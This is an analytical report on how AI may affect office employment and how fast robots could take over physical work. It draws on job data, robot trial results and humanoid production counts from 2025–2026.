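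A rise in coding activity does not necessarily mean an equal rise in useful output, because writing code is only one step in producing a program that people use. Somebody also has to decide what to build, review the code, test it and persuade customers to try the program. If those steps take as long as before, programmers can write almost three times as much code without releasing three times as many products. Some of the extra code may also have little value. These limits could loosen as AI takes on reviewing and testing.

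### Hiring, freelancing and unemployment

Young people's employment provides some of the strongest evidence that AI may already be affecting jobs. In their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. This gap is relative and could come largely from employers hiring fewer beginners, so it does not mean that 19% of those workers lost their jobs.

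Remote work is a rival explanation. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI can also be done from home, and beginners may learn more slowly when they work apart from experienced colleagues. Employers with remote teams might therefore hire fewer beginners even if AI had never improved. They might also find it easier to hire abroad.

Comparing jobs that differ only in AI exposure, or only in whether they are remote, would help separate the two explanations. If AI is responsible, the gap should appear in exposed on-site jobs and be small in remote jobs with little exposure. If remote work is responsible, the pattern should be the reverse. Both could contribute, in which case the 19% would overstate AI's effect.

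Automation should affect freelancing sooner than ordinary employment, because clients can stop hiring freelancers without dismissing anybody. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles. They followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers and about 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. After ChatGPT appeared, demand in the most exposed categories fell by about 7%. Freelancers' education, work history and client ratings became 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired, while their hourly rate became more useful.

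Demand fell in this period even though the best agents could complete only a few per cent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. AI can reduce what clients spend on freelancers without completing whole projects. Someone who drafts a report with a chatbot might hire an editor for two hours instead of a writer for ten. The growing importance of price also suggests that AI may reduce the market value of experience before it eliminates the work.

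Demand has grown for other kinds of freelance work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects. Both companies benefit if people believe AI creates freelance work, but the result is compatible with Siddiq and Zhang's, because clients can buy less routine writing while paying more for help with new AI tools.

Layoffs also suggest that AI has had limited effects so far. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas of more than 100,000 US job cuts that companies attributed to AI in the first half of 2026. That is less than 0.1% of US jobs. The true number could be lower, because companies can blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or higher, because they can leave posts empty without announcing it.

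National figures show no sign of mass displacement. Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, reports that the unemployment rate fell to 4.03%, its lowest since January 2025. Payrolls shrank by 6,000, which he considers ordinary monthly noise. A low overall rate could hide losses in particular office jobs if the people who lost them found other work or stopped looking. The loss of most remote jobs would be much harder to hide, because remote jobs make up more than a third of US employment by Dingel and Neiman's upper estimate.

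### How soon the lag could start

None of these data series yet shows AI taking over remote work wholesale, and AI's capabilities are clearly ahead of its adoption. AI cannot yet do nearly all remote work, so the lag between automating white-collar work and automating physical labour has not started.

The tests leave a wide range of possible dates for when AI could complete almost all freelance projects. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to about 16% in eight months, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. If the score multiplied by the same factor again, it would reach almost 100% in another eight months. If it instead rose by the same number of percentage points every eight months, getting there would take a little over four years. Two scores are too few to show which path is more likely, and the last few per cent of projects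 may be much harder than the rest.

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers on over 6,000 text-based tasks from O*NET. They found that AI mostly improved gradually across many tasks at once, with little evidence of sudden jumps in a few. The study covers only tasks that a language model can attempt in text, but its results suggest that employers and governments would see office work becoming easier to automate before AI could do nearly all of it.

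Slow adoption would also delay office workers' need for manual jobs. If firms took ten years to adopt AI that could already do every remote job, many office workers would keep their jobs while manufacturers built the first large generations of robots. If firms took two years, those workers would be looking for manual jobs while robots were still scarce.

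## What robot trials show about physical work

In trials, robots can fold laundry, spread peanut butter and unlock doors, often after only a few hours of extra training on each task. They fail much more often when an object is in a new place or the task is new, and trials of 10 or 20 attempts cannot show how a robot would perform over months of shifts. These trials are still the best evidence on how soon AI could control a robot body and whether existing bodies are good enough.

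### How a robot turns an instruction into movement

Many new general-purpose robots run on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Engineers usually start with a model that has learned from text and pictures and can already recognise objects such as teapots. They then train it on recordings of robots at work. People make many of these recordings by teleoperation, steering the robot with a headset or a second copy of its arms while a computer stores the images and joint positions. The model learns to predict the operator's next movements.

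*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues) describes a model of this kind from the company Physical Intelligence. A network with four billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) interprets the images and the instruction, and a smaller one with 860 million parameters produces the movements. On most of the company's robots, the model plans 50 movements at a time, enough for one second. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25, and the model then plans again from new images, so it can correct itself two or three times a second.

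Slower models guide this fast loop. One breaks a long job, such as cleaning a kitchen, into steps like opening the fridge door. Another can generate a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later, because the words "open the fridge door" do not specify how to hold the handle.

Google DeepMind splits the work in a similar way. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes a reasoning model that plans tasks lasting several minutes and checks progress, while a second model moves the robot. The system can walk a humanoid across a room to put a watering can on a shelf, and it can tie knots with a five-fingered hand. Engineers can adapt a smaller version to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. Parada gives no success rates and acknowledges that the robots still need to move faster.

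Humanoids also have to keep their balance. *CLIFT* (2026) used a Google model to choose a humanoid's arm and hand joint angles and its walking speed and direction, and left balance to a separate controller. The model planned 1.6 seconds at a time and made a new plan only after the robot finished the old one. If a plate slipped early in a plan, the arms could keep following that outdated plan for more than a second.

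Robot recordings are expensive, so being able to train models on flawed ones is useful. Ai and colleagues label each recording with its length, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When they run the robot, they ask the model for fast, top-quality movements without mistakes. In a laundry-folding test, adding lower-quality recordings could worsen a model trained without labels, but a model trained with labels kept improving. A company can therefore train on much of what its robots do, including failed trials, which weakens the argument that robots can't learn physical skills until people record perfect demonstrations.

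### Familiar and unfamiliar conditions

Ai and colleagues report that their model's success rate is often above 90% on tasks from its training data. The rate falls to 60–80% on new tasks, or on familiar tasks with a robot that has never done them. Other groups have found similar or larger drops when they changed something about a task.

In *EATR-Stereo* (2026), a humanoid had to walk to a bottle and handle it. It grasped the bottle in all 20 trials but finished the task in 12. It completed 90% of the stages when the bottle stood in a position from the training data and 70% when the position was new. *Z-sight* (2026) reports that a Xiaomi model did far worse on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated test for two-armed robots, when the conditions varied at random.

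| Source | What changed | Familiar conditions | Unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ai and colleagues | The task, or the robot doing it | Often above 90% | 60–80% |
| *EATR-Stereo* | Position of the bottle | 90% | 70% |
| *Z-sight* | Simulated conditions, Xiaomi's model | 63% | 18% |

The three rows measure different things, so their values cannot be compared with each other, but each shows a drop. Better methods can reduce the drop. *Z-sight*'s model predicts how the scene will change as well as how the robot should move. It succeeded 84% of the time on a task that required walking between tables to pick something up, compared with 39% for a competing method. Models that predicted only movements got sharply worse when the targets appeared in random positions.

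Robots still make mistakes on tasks they have been trained on. *TAO-DA* (2026) compared several models on a humanoid made by the Chinese company AGIBOT, after training each on the same 9,080 teleoperated recordings. The best model averaged an 88% success rate on tasks that needed one arm, such as picking up an object and putting it in the right place. An older model from Physical Intelligence averaged 80.5%.

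General-purpose language models are a separate case, because they may have had little or no training on robot movements. In 2025, a manufacturing case study found that language models failed to plan how to machine a part. Newer models can help design parts for 3D printing and can direct a robot arm, though still not very well. In *Robo-Harness K1* (2026), an agent built on Google's Gemini controlled a robot with an arm, a gripper and a moving base in RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchens. The agent succeeded in 53 of 240 attempts, or 22%.

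The robot failed every attempt at some tasks, even though it succeeded at the reverse task half the time. It moved an item from a cabinet to the counter in five of ten attempts, but never moved one from the counter to a cabinet. It also turned the microwave off in five of ten attempts, but never turned it on. With only ten attempts per task, some of this could be bad luck. A robot with a 25% success rate would still fail all ten attempts about 6% of the time.

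These results are evidence that current language models cannot yet run robots well. They are weaker evidence against Binder's claim that an AI able to do every remote job could learn to run them well, since current models cannot do every remote job.

### Holson's household tasks

Many groups design the tests for their own robots. In 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson proposed a shared target in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, which challenged developers to have robots complete 15 chores, including opening awkward doors, turning a sock inside out, using a key, peeling an orange and washing a greasy pan. Entrants had to post an uncut video, at normal speed, of a robot working without a person controlling it. The robot could take up to ten times as long as Holson had.

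Holson chose tasks that he thought existing methods could not handle. Teleoperators usually could not feel how hard the robot was pushing or control its fingers separately. The robots had no sense of touch and, judging from videos, were accurate to only about one to three centimetres. He expected the hardest tasks to be solved in 12 to 18 months.

Robots completed nearly all of the Robot Olympics tasks in three months. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes how the company did most of this by further training an existing model, with less than nine hours of recordings for most tasks. Although its robots had simple grippers and no force sensors, they could spread peanut butter because a camera near the gripper showed how much the knife bent and the bread compressed.

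On average, the robots succeeded only 52% of the time and got 72% of the way through a task. When the company used the same lessons to train a model with no earlier robot training, that model never succeeded and averaged 9% progress. Training on other physical tasks evidently helps a model a great deal in learning a new one, much as training on general text helps a language model.

Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* credits Physical Intelligence with 11 of the 15 tasks, though the count depends on how strictly one applies the rules. The company's robot peeled the orange with a tool, which the rules did not allow, and picked the key up from a table, although Holson had wanted it dropped into the robot's hand. GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026) later reported that a Chinese company, Xingdong Era, had peeled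 an orange without tools and 35% faster. If the report is right, robots overcame one of the remaining limits within a few months.

The speed of these results led Holson to shorten his estimate for home robots from at least 15 years away to at least six. He then set 15 harder tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, which require more force, quicker reactions and cooperation with people. They include hammering a nail flush with the wood, catching an egg, putting on a duvet cover and helping a person carry a coffee table through a door. Binder wrote in 2026 that robots had still not completed this set.

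Nature's *'Robot Olympics' reveal humanoids' rapid progress — and flaws* (2026) reports that humanoids also struggled to hammer nails at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing that August, though they broke sporting records. The fastest ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds, quicker than Usain Bolt's world record, while the previous year's winner took more than 20. Sprinting on a straight track requires very little error correction. Jonathan Roberts, a robotics professor at Queensland University of Technology, considers the practical events a better test because a robot has to notice when a cable is at the wrong angle or a package has shifted, and recover without help.

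### What a demonstration video leaves out

A person may be remotely controlling the robot in a video, and viewers usually cannot tell from its movements. Even in the Beijing games, just over 40% of events required full autonomy, according to the Australian broadcaster SBS, which cited the sponsor Huawei.

A video also leaves out the failed takes. A robot that succeeds 52% of the time needs about two attempts, on average, to produce a clean recording. One that succeeds 5% of the time needs about 20, which a team could film in an afternoon if the task is short. An uncut video rules out some tricks, but the robot may still have failed many times before it was filmed succeeding.

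One successful run of a long task shows that a robot can complete it, but not how often. *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* quotes the robot maker Figure's account of Helix 02, a three-layer control system that carried out 61 actions in an autonomous four-minute task. If each action had a 99% chance of success and mistakes were independent, the robot would complete the whole sequence only about 54% of the time.

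A robot's performance also depends on the setting. In April 2026 a humanoid ran a half marathon in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, faster than the human record, but it had a premapped course and a crew of handlers, according to Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026). Holson similarly warns that a robot that turns one sock inside out may fail with a different sock, on a different table or in different light.

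Video editing can also hide how slow a robot is. Holson dropped his rule against sped-up videos in the second round because companies were so reluctant to follow it. A robot that took ten times as long as a person would do about 17 hours' worth of human work a week even if it never stopped, which is less than half a full-time job.

### Whether brains or bodies are the limit

Better AI could quickly make existing robots useful if control is the main obstacle. If the robots' bodies are also inadequate, physical work will probably lag further behind white-collar work, because engineers will have to design better bodies before factories can produce useful robots in large numbers.

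The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that robots' bodies are inadequate, mainly because they lack a sense of touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. Brooks says that no robot hand has shown much general dexterity, and that today's humanoids will not learn it because their makers do not try to reproduce this sense. Without the right sensors, a company cannot record what an operator's hand would have felt, so more recordings of the same kind would not supply the missing touch data.

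Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, puts more weight on missing training data. The web is full of text, but people rarely write down how to move an arm while scrubbing a pan, and most could not explain it. Holson told Scientific American that each step towards working in more varied conditions seems to take about ten times as much data. After three such steps, a task that needed nine hours of recordings would need 9,000. A hundred operators could record that in about 11 eight-hour days, which a well-funded company could easily afford for one task. Repeating this for thousands of tasks would be much harder, so the total data needed depends heavily on how far skills carry over from one task to the next.

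Binder replies that existing robot bodies can do much more than existing AI can make them do. If a humanoid can load a dishwasher under a remote operator's control, its body is capable of the task, even if no AI can yet do it alone. Teleoperation is clumsy, so it probably understates what the body could do under better control. People also manage with much less than a healthy hand. Some amputees work with split hooks, and someone with numb fingertips grips too hard and fumbles quick movements but can still lift a full glass without spilling it.

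Binder also points out that machines do not have to work the way people do. A robot with a drill mounted on its arm needs no hand to hold it. Engineers can design parts with pins that guide them into place and connectors that machines can join. When a module breaks, a robot can swap it for a new one, leaving the delicate repair to be done at a workbench.

Binder concedes that some work would remain difficult. One example is routing flexible cables, which move unpredictably. Machines already cut, strip and crimp the wires for vehicles and appliances, but people still do most of the assembly. Another is work by feel, such as fastening a connector behind a flange where no camera can see it. He guesses that engineers would fail to automate a few per cent of the tasks in his industrial economy if they had to automate everything today.

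Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers robotics, have a similar disagreement in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*. Cotra thinks robots are not very useful today mainly because of their limited intelligence. Lee thinks their hands and balance are also much worse than a person's, and he doubts that engineers know how to build anything like self-healing skin.

Holson's tasks support Binder's view on touch, at least for light work. Holson had expected the key insertion and peanut butter tasks to require force sensing, but cameras were enough. The same trials also exposed limits in the robot's body. Physical Intelligence could not attempt to hang up a dress shirt because its robot's gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve. A narrower gripper might solve that problem, but a hand narrow, strong and durable enough for many jobs would take more work to develop.

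Physical Intelligence's shirt-folding test compares a model with human teleoperators more directly. The model had learned to fold shirts with small, light arms. When researchers moved it to a pair of large industrial arms, it succeeded 80% of the time. Ten of the company's most experienced teleoperators, who had also never folded a shirt with the larger arms, succeeded 80.6% of the time. Practice and better controls would probably have improved their results. But the robot failed about one time in five even under human control, so an AI that only matched a teleoperator would not make that robot a reliable worker.

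Most of this evidence concerns light work on tables and in homes. Binder notes that humanoid demonstrations rarely include power tools, digging or anything else that needs much force. He thinks this reflects companies' choice to make robots that are safe in homes, and he may be right. But there is still little direct evidence on whether robots can do the work of electricians, builders and mechanics, which he expects them to take over.

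### Robots in paid work

Self-driving cars are the clearest example of how long it can take to turn a working prototype into a product. Waymo's cars were on public roads in 2009, but Holson could not buy a ride in one until 2024. Cars were already fast and durable, so most of that time went into developing software and sensors and proving the cars were safe. Lee recalls that about ten years ago Waymo's software could handle 99% of situations correctly, but nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

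Waymo now operates in more than ten US cities, and its cars have driven hundreds of millions of kilometres. According to Binder, Waymo still has to map each new city and adapt its software. He expects human-level AI to make this unnecessary.

The 15-year delay is probably too pessimistic for factory work. A car cannot simply stop on a motorway whenever its software is uncertain, and a mistake can kill somebody. A factory robot can often stop and wait for help, and a dropped part may cost only a few dollars. Home robots fall in between, because they work around children and pets but can move slowly.

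Simple robots have spread much further than humanoids. Amazon uses more than a million mobile robots to move goods around its warehouses. Loading and unloading lorries is harder because packages vary in size, shape and weight. The chief executive of FedEx said in early 2026 that its robots for this work were still at the pilot stage. He wanted machines with more joints than a person, perhaps including extra elbows.

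Lee argues that a simple machine can often do 90% of a factory task if a worker puts a box of parts next to it. A humanoid that could fetch the box would save only that worker's time, and it would cost more and break more often. The most automated factories could therefore be slow to adopt humanoids. A flexible robot is more useful in workplaces where small batches and changing products make a fixed machine less practical.

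Trials in car plants, such as Figure's with BMW, could help to show how much physical work robots can do without help if companies publish hours worked, tasks completed and human interventions together. Moving a large number of parts is much more impressive if a person stepped in once a week than if an engineer stood beside the robot throughout.

Even robots that work can spread slowly. Six years before his conversation with Cotra, Lee visited a university where Starship's delivery robots, boxes on wheels that travel at four miles an hour, were already delivering lunch. He expected them to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still uncommon. Lee isn't sure why, but suspects a combination of repairs, human support and low profit margins.

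### Reliability, repair and battery life

A robot that works most of the time can still require a lot of human labour. Suppose a robot needs one minute per job, and a person needs five minutes to sort out each failure while the robot stands idle. If failures never coincide, the success rate determines how many robots one person can look after.

| Success rate | Time the robot spends working | Robots per person |
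|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 67% | 3 |
| 99% | 95% | 21 |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 201 |

The durations are invented, but other durations would give the same pattern. Raising the success rate from 80% to 90% halves the human labour needed for each job, and raising it from 90% to 99% cuts the remainder by nine-tenths. At current success rates on unfamiliar tasks, one person could usually look after only one or two robots. An AI that could detect and correct its own mistakes would reduce the labour needed, because many failures would take a few seconds to fix and no human time.

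Better AI can't make up for hardware failures such as a worn-out motor in a joint. Lee gives the example of a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because its elbow motor wears down. A million such robots would need a million repairs a week. If each technician could do 25 repairs a week, that would take 40,000 technicians. If each robot broke down only once every six months, about 1,500 technicians would be enough.

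Employers also need more robots because batteries run down. Gulf Today's *Humanoid robots showcase skills at Ancient Olympia* (2025) describes humanoids that sometimes froze and waited for a battery change at a public event in Greece in September 2025. If a robot worked for two hours and then charged for one, an employer would need three robots to keep two at work. Robots that could swap their own batteries would remove most of this need for extra robots.

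Walking robots also have to use energy just to stay upright. Holson points out that a robot catching itself from a fall has to move a leg very fast, which is dangerous for anyone nearby, and that a humanoid falls over if it loses power. He prefers robots with arms on a wheeled base. They would be safer and could probably do most work on flat floors, though they would be little use on ladders or stairs.

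Binder treats durability as an ordinary engineering problem. Industrial arms can already lift up to 2,300 kilograms, and manufacturers sell sealed versions that survive in foundries. But those arms are bolted to the floor and plugged into the mains, so they can be as heavy as necessary. A humanoid has to carry its own motors and battery, and making a joint stronger usually makes it heavier. Engineers may well solve this, but they will need to see which parts wear out first in robots that have worked for thousands of hours.

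Until then, people would have to keep the robots running. Binder considers maintenance and repair among the hardest jobs to automate, so a large fleet of unreliable robots could create demand for the workers that robots are least able to replace.

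## What production records show about robot output

Manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, compared with roughly 600,000 industrial robots and 33 million wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners. Humanoid output has since grown several-fold, but few of the new machines do production work. Even with much better AI, people would keep many manual jobs until factories had built millions more.

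### Output in 2025

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, estimates the 2025 output of five kinds of robot. It also uses the trend from 2022 to 2025 to calculate how long each kind's yearly output takes to double. The last column below converts the doubling time into annual growth.

| Kind of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
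|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 4x |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months | 2.3x |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years | 1.1x |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years | 1.2x |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 1.3x |

If humanoid output kept doubling every six months, it would reach about 65 million a year by 2031. Denain and Rivière think this trend is probably anomalous. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. Most buyers also wanted humanoids for research or marketing, so their purchases are a poor guide to what employers would order if the robots could do useful work.

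Denain and Rivière put more trust in the figures for quadrupeds, which customers already use for inspection and security. Chinese manufacturers charge over 90% less for these robots than the American company Boston Dynamics, and the cheapest sells for about $1,600. Robotic arms are a much older product. Their output now grows slowly, but it has sped up before, when the expansion of Chinese manufacturing ended a long plateau in the 2010s.

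*Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), from the industry's trade body, the International Federation of Robotics, reports that the stock of working industrial robots grew by 9% in 2025 and yearly installations grew by 11%. Таралеж's *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят* (2026), a Bulgarian news report, gives totals of 5.08 million robots in operation and 603,000 installed that year. The stock therefore rose by about 420,000, and the other 180,000 or so new robots replaced ones that left service. A large stock of humanoids would also need replacements, so part of each year's output would not increase the number at work.

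Almost all the growth in installations came from China. Chinese factories installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, 20% more than the year before and 59% of the world total, according to ABC Color's *Cinco millones de robots funcionan actualmente en fábricas de todo el mundo* (2026). Installations in the rest of the world stayed at about 250,000. US factories installed 38,400 and German factories 24,800. The federation expects 655,000 installations worldwide in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. At that rate, annual installations would take about ten years to double, so the federation evidently does not expect a sudden rush of demand.

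### Humanoid shipments in 2026

Humanoid shipments rose several-fold in the first half of 2026, but nobody knows exactly how many robots shipped. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) reports the lowest count below, from the research firm Smart Analytics Global. The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026) gives Counterpoint Research's count, and Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) gives the market researcher IDC's. Yicai Global's *Chinese Firms Dominate Global Humanoid Robot Revenue Ranking, Frost & Sullivan Says* (2026) reports a much higher total from the consultancy Frost & Sullivan. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) and Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) report two Chinese industry groups' figures, which cover only Chinese shipments.

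| Who counted | Humanoids, January to June 2026 | AgiBot | Unitree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | 8,400 | 5,900 |
| Counterpoint Research | Over 22,000 | About 9,700 | Over 7,000 |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 | Over 8,600 | – |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | Over 30,000 (China only) | – | – |
| Frost & Sullivan | 36,000 | – | – |
| Committee of 100 | Over 40,000 (China only) | – | – |

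AgiBot, a Shanghai company founded in 2023, has overtaken Unitree in humanoids. Unitree, based in Hangzhou, leads the market for four-legged robots. According to the two lowest counts, the two companies together ship about three-quarters of the world's humanoids. In Counterpoint's ranking, three more Chinese companies follow far behind: Galbot with 5%, UBTech with 4.4% and Leju Robotics with 2.9%.

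Most estimates put China's share of shipments at 95% or more, but two accounts of the same IDC data differ. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) gives 95%, while Gasgoo gives 77.9%. The lower figure may be the share of robots that went to customers in China, and the higher one the share that Chinese companies made. Gasgoo also uses the Chinese total behind its 77.9% figure to calculate AgiBot's share of the Chinese market, which fits this explanation.

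This concentration matters more since the US government restricted imports. In late July 2026, it banned some Chinese humanoids and quadrupeds, and related parts, on security grounds, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng* (2026). If the ban lasts and widens, American employers will depend on domestic manufacturers that have built very few humanoids. The robot shortage could then last longer in the United States than in China.

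Growth rates are more reliable than totals when the same firm counted both years. Smart Analytics Global counted 5,100 humanoids in the first half of 2025 and 3.7 times as many in the first half of 2026. IDC's count grew by a factor of 5.3 in a year. These increases imply doubling times of about six and five months respectively, so the rapid growth that Denain and Rivière distrust had not yet slowed by the middle of 2026.

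### Why the counts disagree

Much of the disagreement between counts comes from small robots. Frost & Sullivan's figure of 36,000 includes small, wheeled and pre-programmed models, some of which are presumably closer to toys than to working machines. EconoTimes' *Musk Sees 100 Million Humanoid Robots by 2031* (2026) reports that only 6,000 were full-size humanoids with what Frost & Sullivan calls embodied intelligence.

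UBTech seems to account for most of the gap between Frost & Sullivan's count and those of the other market researchers. Frost & Sullivan credits the company with more than 16,120 humanoids in the first half of 2026, while Counterpoint's 4.4% share implies fewer than 1,000. Using Counterpoint's figure for UBTech would cut Frost & Sullivan's world total to about 21,000, close to Counterpoint's total. Frost & Sullivan also counted nearly 13,840 UBTech robots in 2025, but UBTech itself reported selling only 1,079 in its full-size category that year, according to China Economic Net's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026).

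Manufacturers also disagree about whether wheeled robots count as humanoids. AgiBot sells some robots with a humanlike upper body on a wheeled base, and Unitree has complained for months about counting them. According to the report *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026), Unitree prefers to advertise the 18,000 two-legged robots it has built in total. Unitree's definition is probably too narrow for measuring how much physical work robots could do, because a wheeled robot with two good arms could do more on a factory floor than a small one that walks.

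Whether a count covers robots built, shipped or sold matters much less. Unitree's stock market prospectus shows that it built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and booked sales of 5,215, which is 9% fewer than it built. The gap could be larger at a company that built robots well ahead of orders, but unsold stock is unlikely to explain why one count is twice another.

The Chinese government's figures are harder to check. Xinhua's *China's output of humanoid robot to exceed 100,000 this year* (2026) reported in July that the industry ministry expected China to produce more than 100,000 humanoid robots in 2026. Wei Wei, who heads the ministry's science and technology department, repeated that forecast on 19 October. *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year* (2026) reports that he also said production had passed 40,000 by the end of June. If he meant production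 since January, Chinese factories would have to build up to 60,000 more in the second half of the year to reach 100,000. Counterpoint expects about 50,000 shipments worldwide in 2026, Smart Analytics Global about 60,000 and Bank of America about 90,000.

Cheap consumer robots could help China reach its official figure of 100,000. PrimeBOT, a Chinese company that sells personal robots from 19,999 yuan (about $3,000), announced its 10,000th in November, 14 days after its 5,000th, according to Global Times. At that pace it would build nearly 20,000 more before the end of the year. Its robots could then make up more than a quarter of the 100,000, but they are meant for homes, shops and schools, so they would replace hardly any factory workers. Building them still gives parts suppliers practice in making motors and joints in large numbers, which could help if demand for working robots grew quickly.

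### Who buys humanoids

Entertainment accounted for 33.6% of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026, the largest share in Counterpoint's breakdown. Data production and research made up 27%, guiding people in public places 19%, manufacturing 12.8% and logistics 4.9%. If these shares apply to Counterpoint's total of 22,000, fewer than 4,000 humanoids went to factories and warehouses.

Frost & Sullivan's estimate is lower still, at 1,200 humanoids bought for production work in the first half of 2026, about 3% of the total. Customers bought 700 in the whole of 2025. The 1,200 sold for $78 million, or $65,000 each, while the others averaged about $13,000. The price difference is another sign that most of the 36,000 were small or simple machines. Sales for production are growing quickly, but a few thousand robots a year could not noticeably reduce demand for manual workers.

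Smart Analytics Global appears to contradict this, putting industrial and commercial uses at more than 70% of shipments, but "commercial" is a broad word. AgiBot's recent customers include a theme park, where more than 300 of its robots perform and give educational tours, and the supermarket chain ASDA, where 100 work as shopping guides. The company also has robots inspecting tablet computers at a factory in Nanchang. All three uses could count as industrial or commercial, though only the last is production work.

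Some of the robots in factories and training centres are used to collect training data. HuffPost Greece, citing Reuters, describes a centre in Liuzhou, southern China, where trainers guide more than 100 humanoids through tasks such as moving boxes. A beginner may need 300 attempts to record one successful movement, and an experienced trainer about 50. The International Federation of Robotics found that some of the roughly 7,000 humanoids sold for industrial and professional use in 2025 were for collecting data. Carmakers testing humanoids usually had fewer than ten.

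### Tesla's promises and results

Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, shows how far output can fall short of a company's plans. Tesla announced the project in August 2021. In April 2025 its chief executive, Elon Musk, said thousands of the robots would be working in Tesla's factories that year. In July 2026 the company was still installing its first Optimus production lines, according to OKDIARIO's *Elon Musk, CEO de Tesla (55 años)* (2026).

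Estimates of how many Optimus robots Tesla made in 2025 vary, but all are under 1,000. Bug's *Globalne instalacije humanoidnih robota dosegle su 16.000 jedinica* (2026) cites Counterpoint's estimate that Tesla had nearly 5% of the world's 16,000 installations, or just under 800. In an opinion column, *Elon Musk a humanoidní roboti*, Bruna (2026) says Tesla delivered only 150. The column gives no source, though Tesla may well have kept most of its robots for its own tests.

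Tesla began producing Optimus robots on its new lines in Fremont, California, in the autumn of 2026. ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026) quotes the company's third-quarter update, which described them as "high-volume lines". Tesla called the robots its first of production quality and said they proved its manufacturing process was suitable for a commercial product. Musk warned investors that output would grow slowly at first. He said engineers still had to make the robot reliable over long periods, and that much work remained before it could do a wide range of jobs on its own.

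Tesla's update describes Optimus production as an "Early Ramp" and gives no production rate or yearly capacity (EconoTimes, *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target*, 2026). Tesla also said that the design and production methods could still change. The announcement is therefore good evidence that Tesla can build Optimus on a production line, but very weak evidence of how many it will build.

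Musk's new target is 20,000 robots a week by the end of 2027. That is just over a million a year, about twice as many as the world's current supply of some precision gearboxes could support. If Tesla started at 100 a week in October 2026, it would have to double output about every eight weeks to meet the target. If it started at 1,000 a week, it would still have to double output every 14 weeks, whereas the whole industry has recently taken about six months to double. Musk has also said that almost every part of the robot is new and has no supply chain, which makes a delay more likely.

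Chinese companies also have ambitious plans. LY iTECH, a contract manufacturer, opened a humanoid factory in Beijing in May 2026 with a designed capacity of 10,000 robots a year. It plans to raise capacity to 100,000 in 2028 and 500,000 in 2030, according to HuffPost Greece. Smart Analytics Global forecasts worldwide shipments of only about 500,000 humanoids in 2030, so either the forecast is too low or much of the planned capacity will go unused. Capacity plans show what investors are preparing for and are a poor substitute for counts of finished robots.

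### How output responded to past demand shocks

Current growth reflects demand for robots whose abilities are still limited. To estimate what would happen if robots suddenly became much more useful, Denain and Rivière looked at products that governments urgently needed during a war. They compared how quickly output grew each year before and after demand jumped. A growth factor of 1.25x means factories made 25% more than in the previous year. The last column shows the acceleration, which is the growth factor after the jump divided by the growth factor before it.

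| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25x | 2.8x | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57x | 4.47x | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32x | 1.91x | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0x | 4.65x | 4.7 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0x | 1.7x | 1.7 |
| FPV drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11x | 1.32x | 1.2 |

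Growth accelerated by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 in the cases that Denain and Rivière consider most comparable. This range covers planes, tanks and shells but not rubber or drones.

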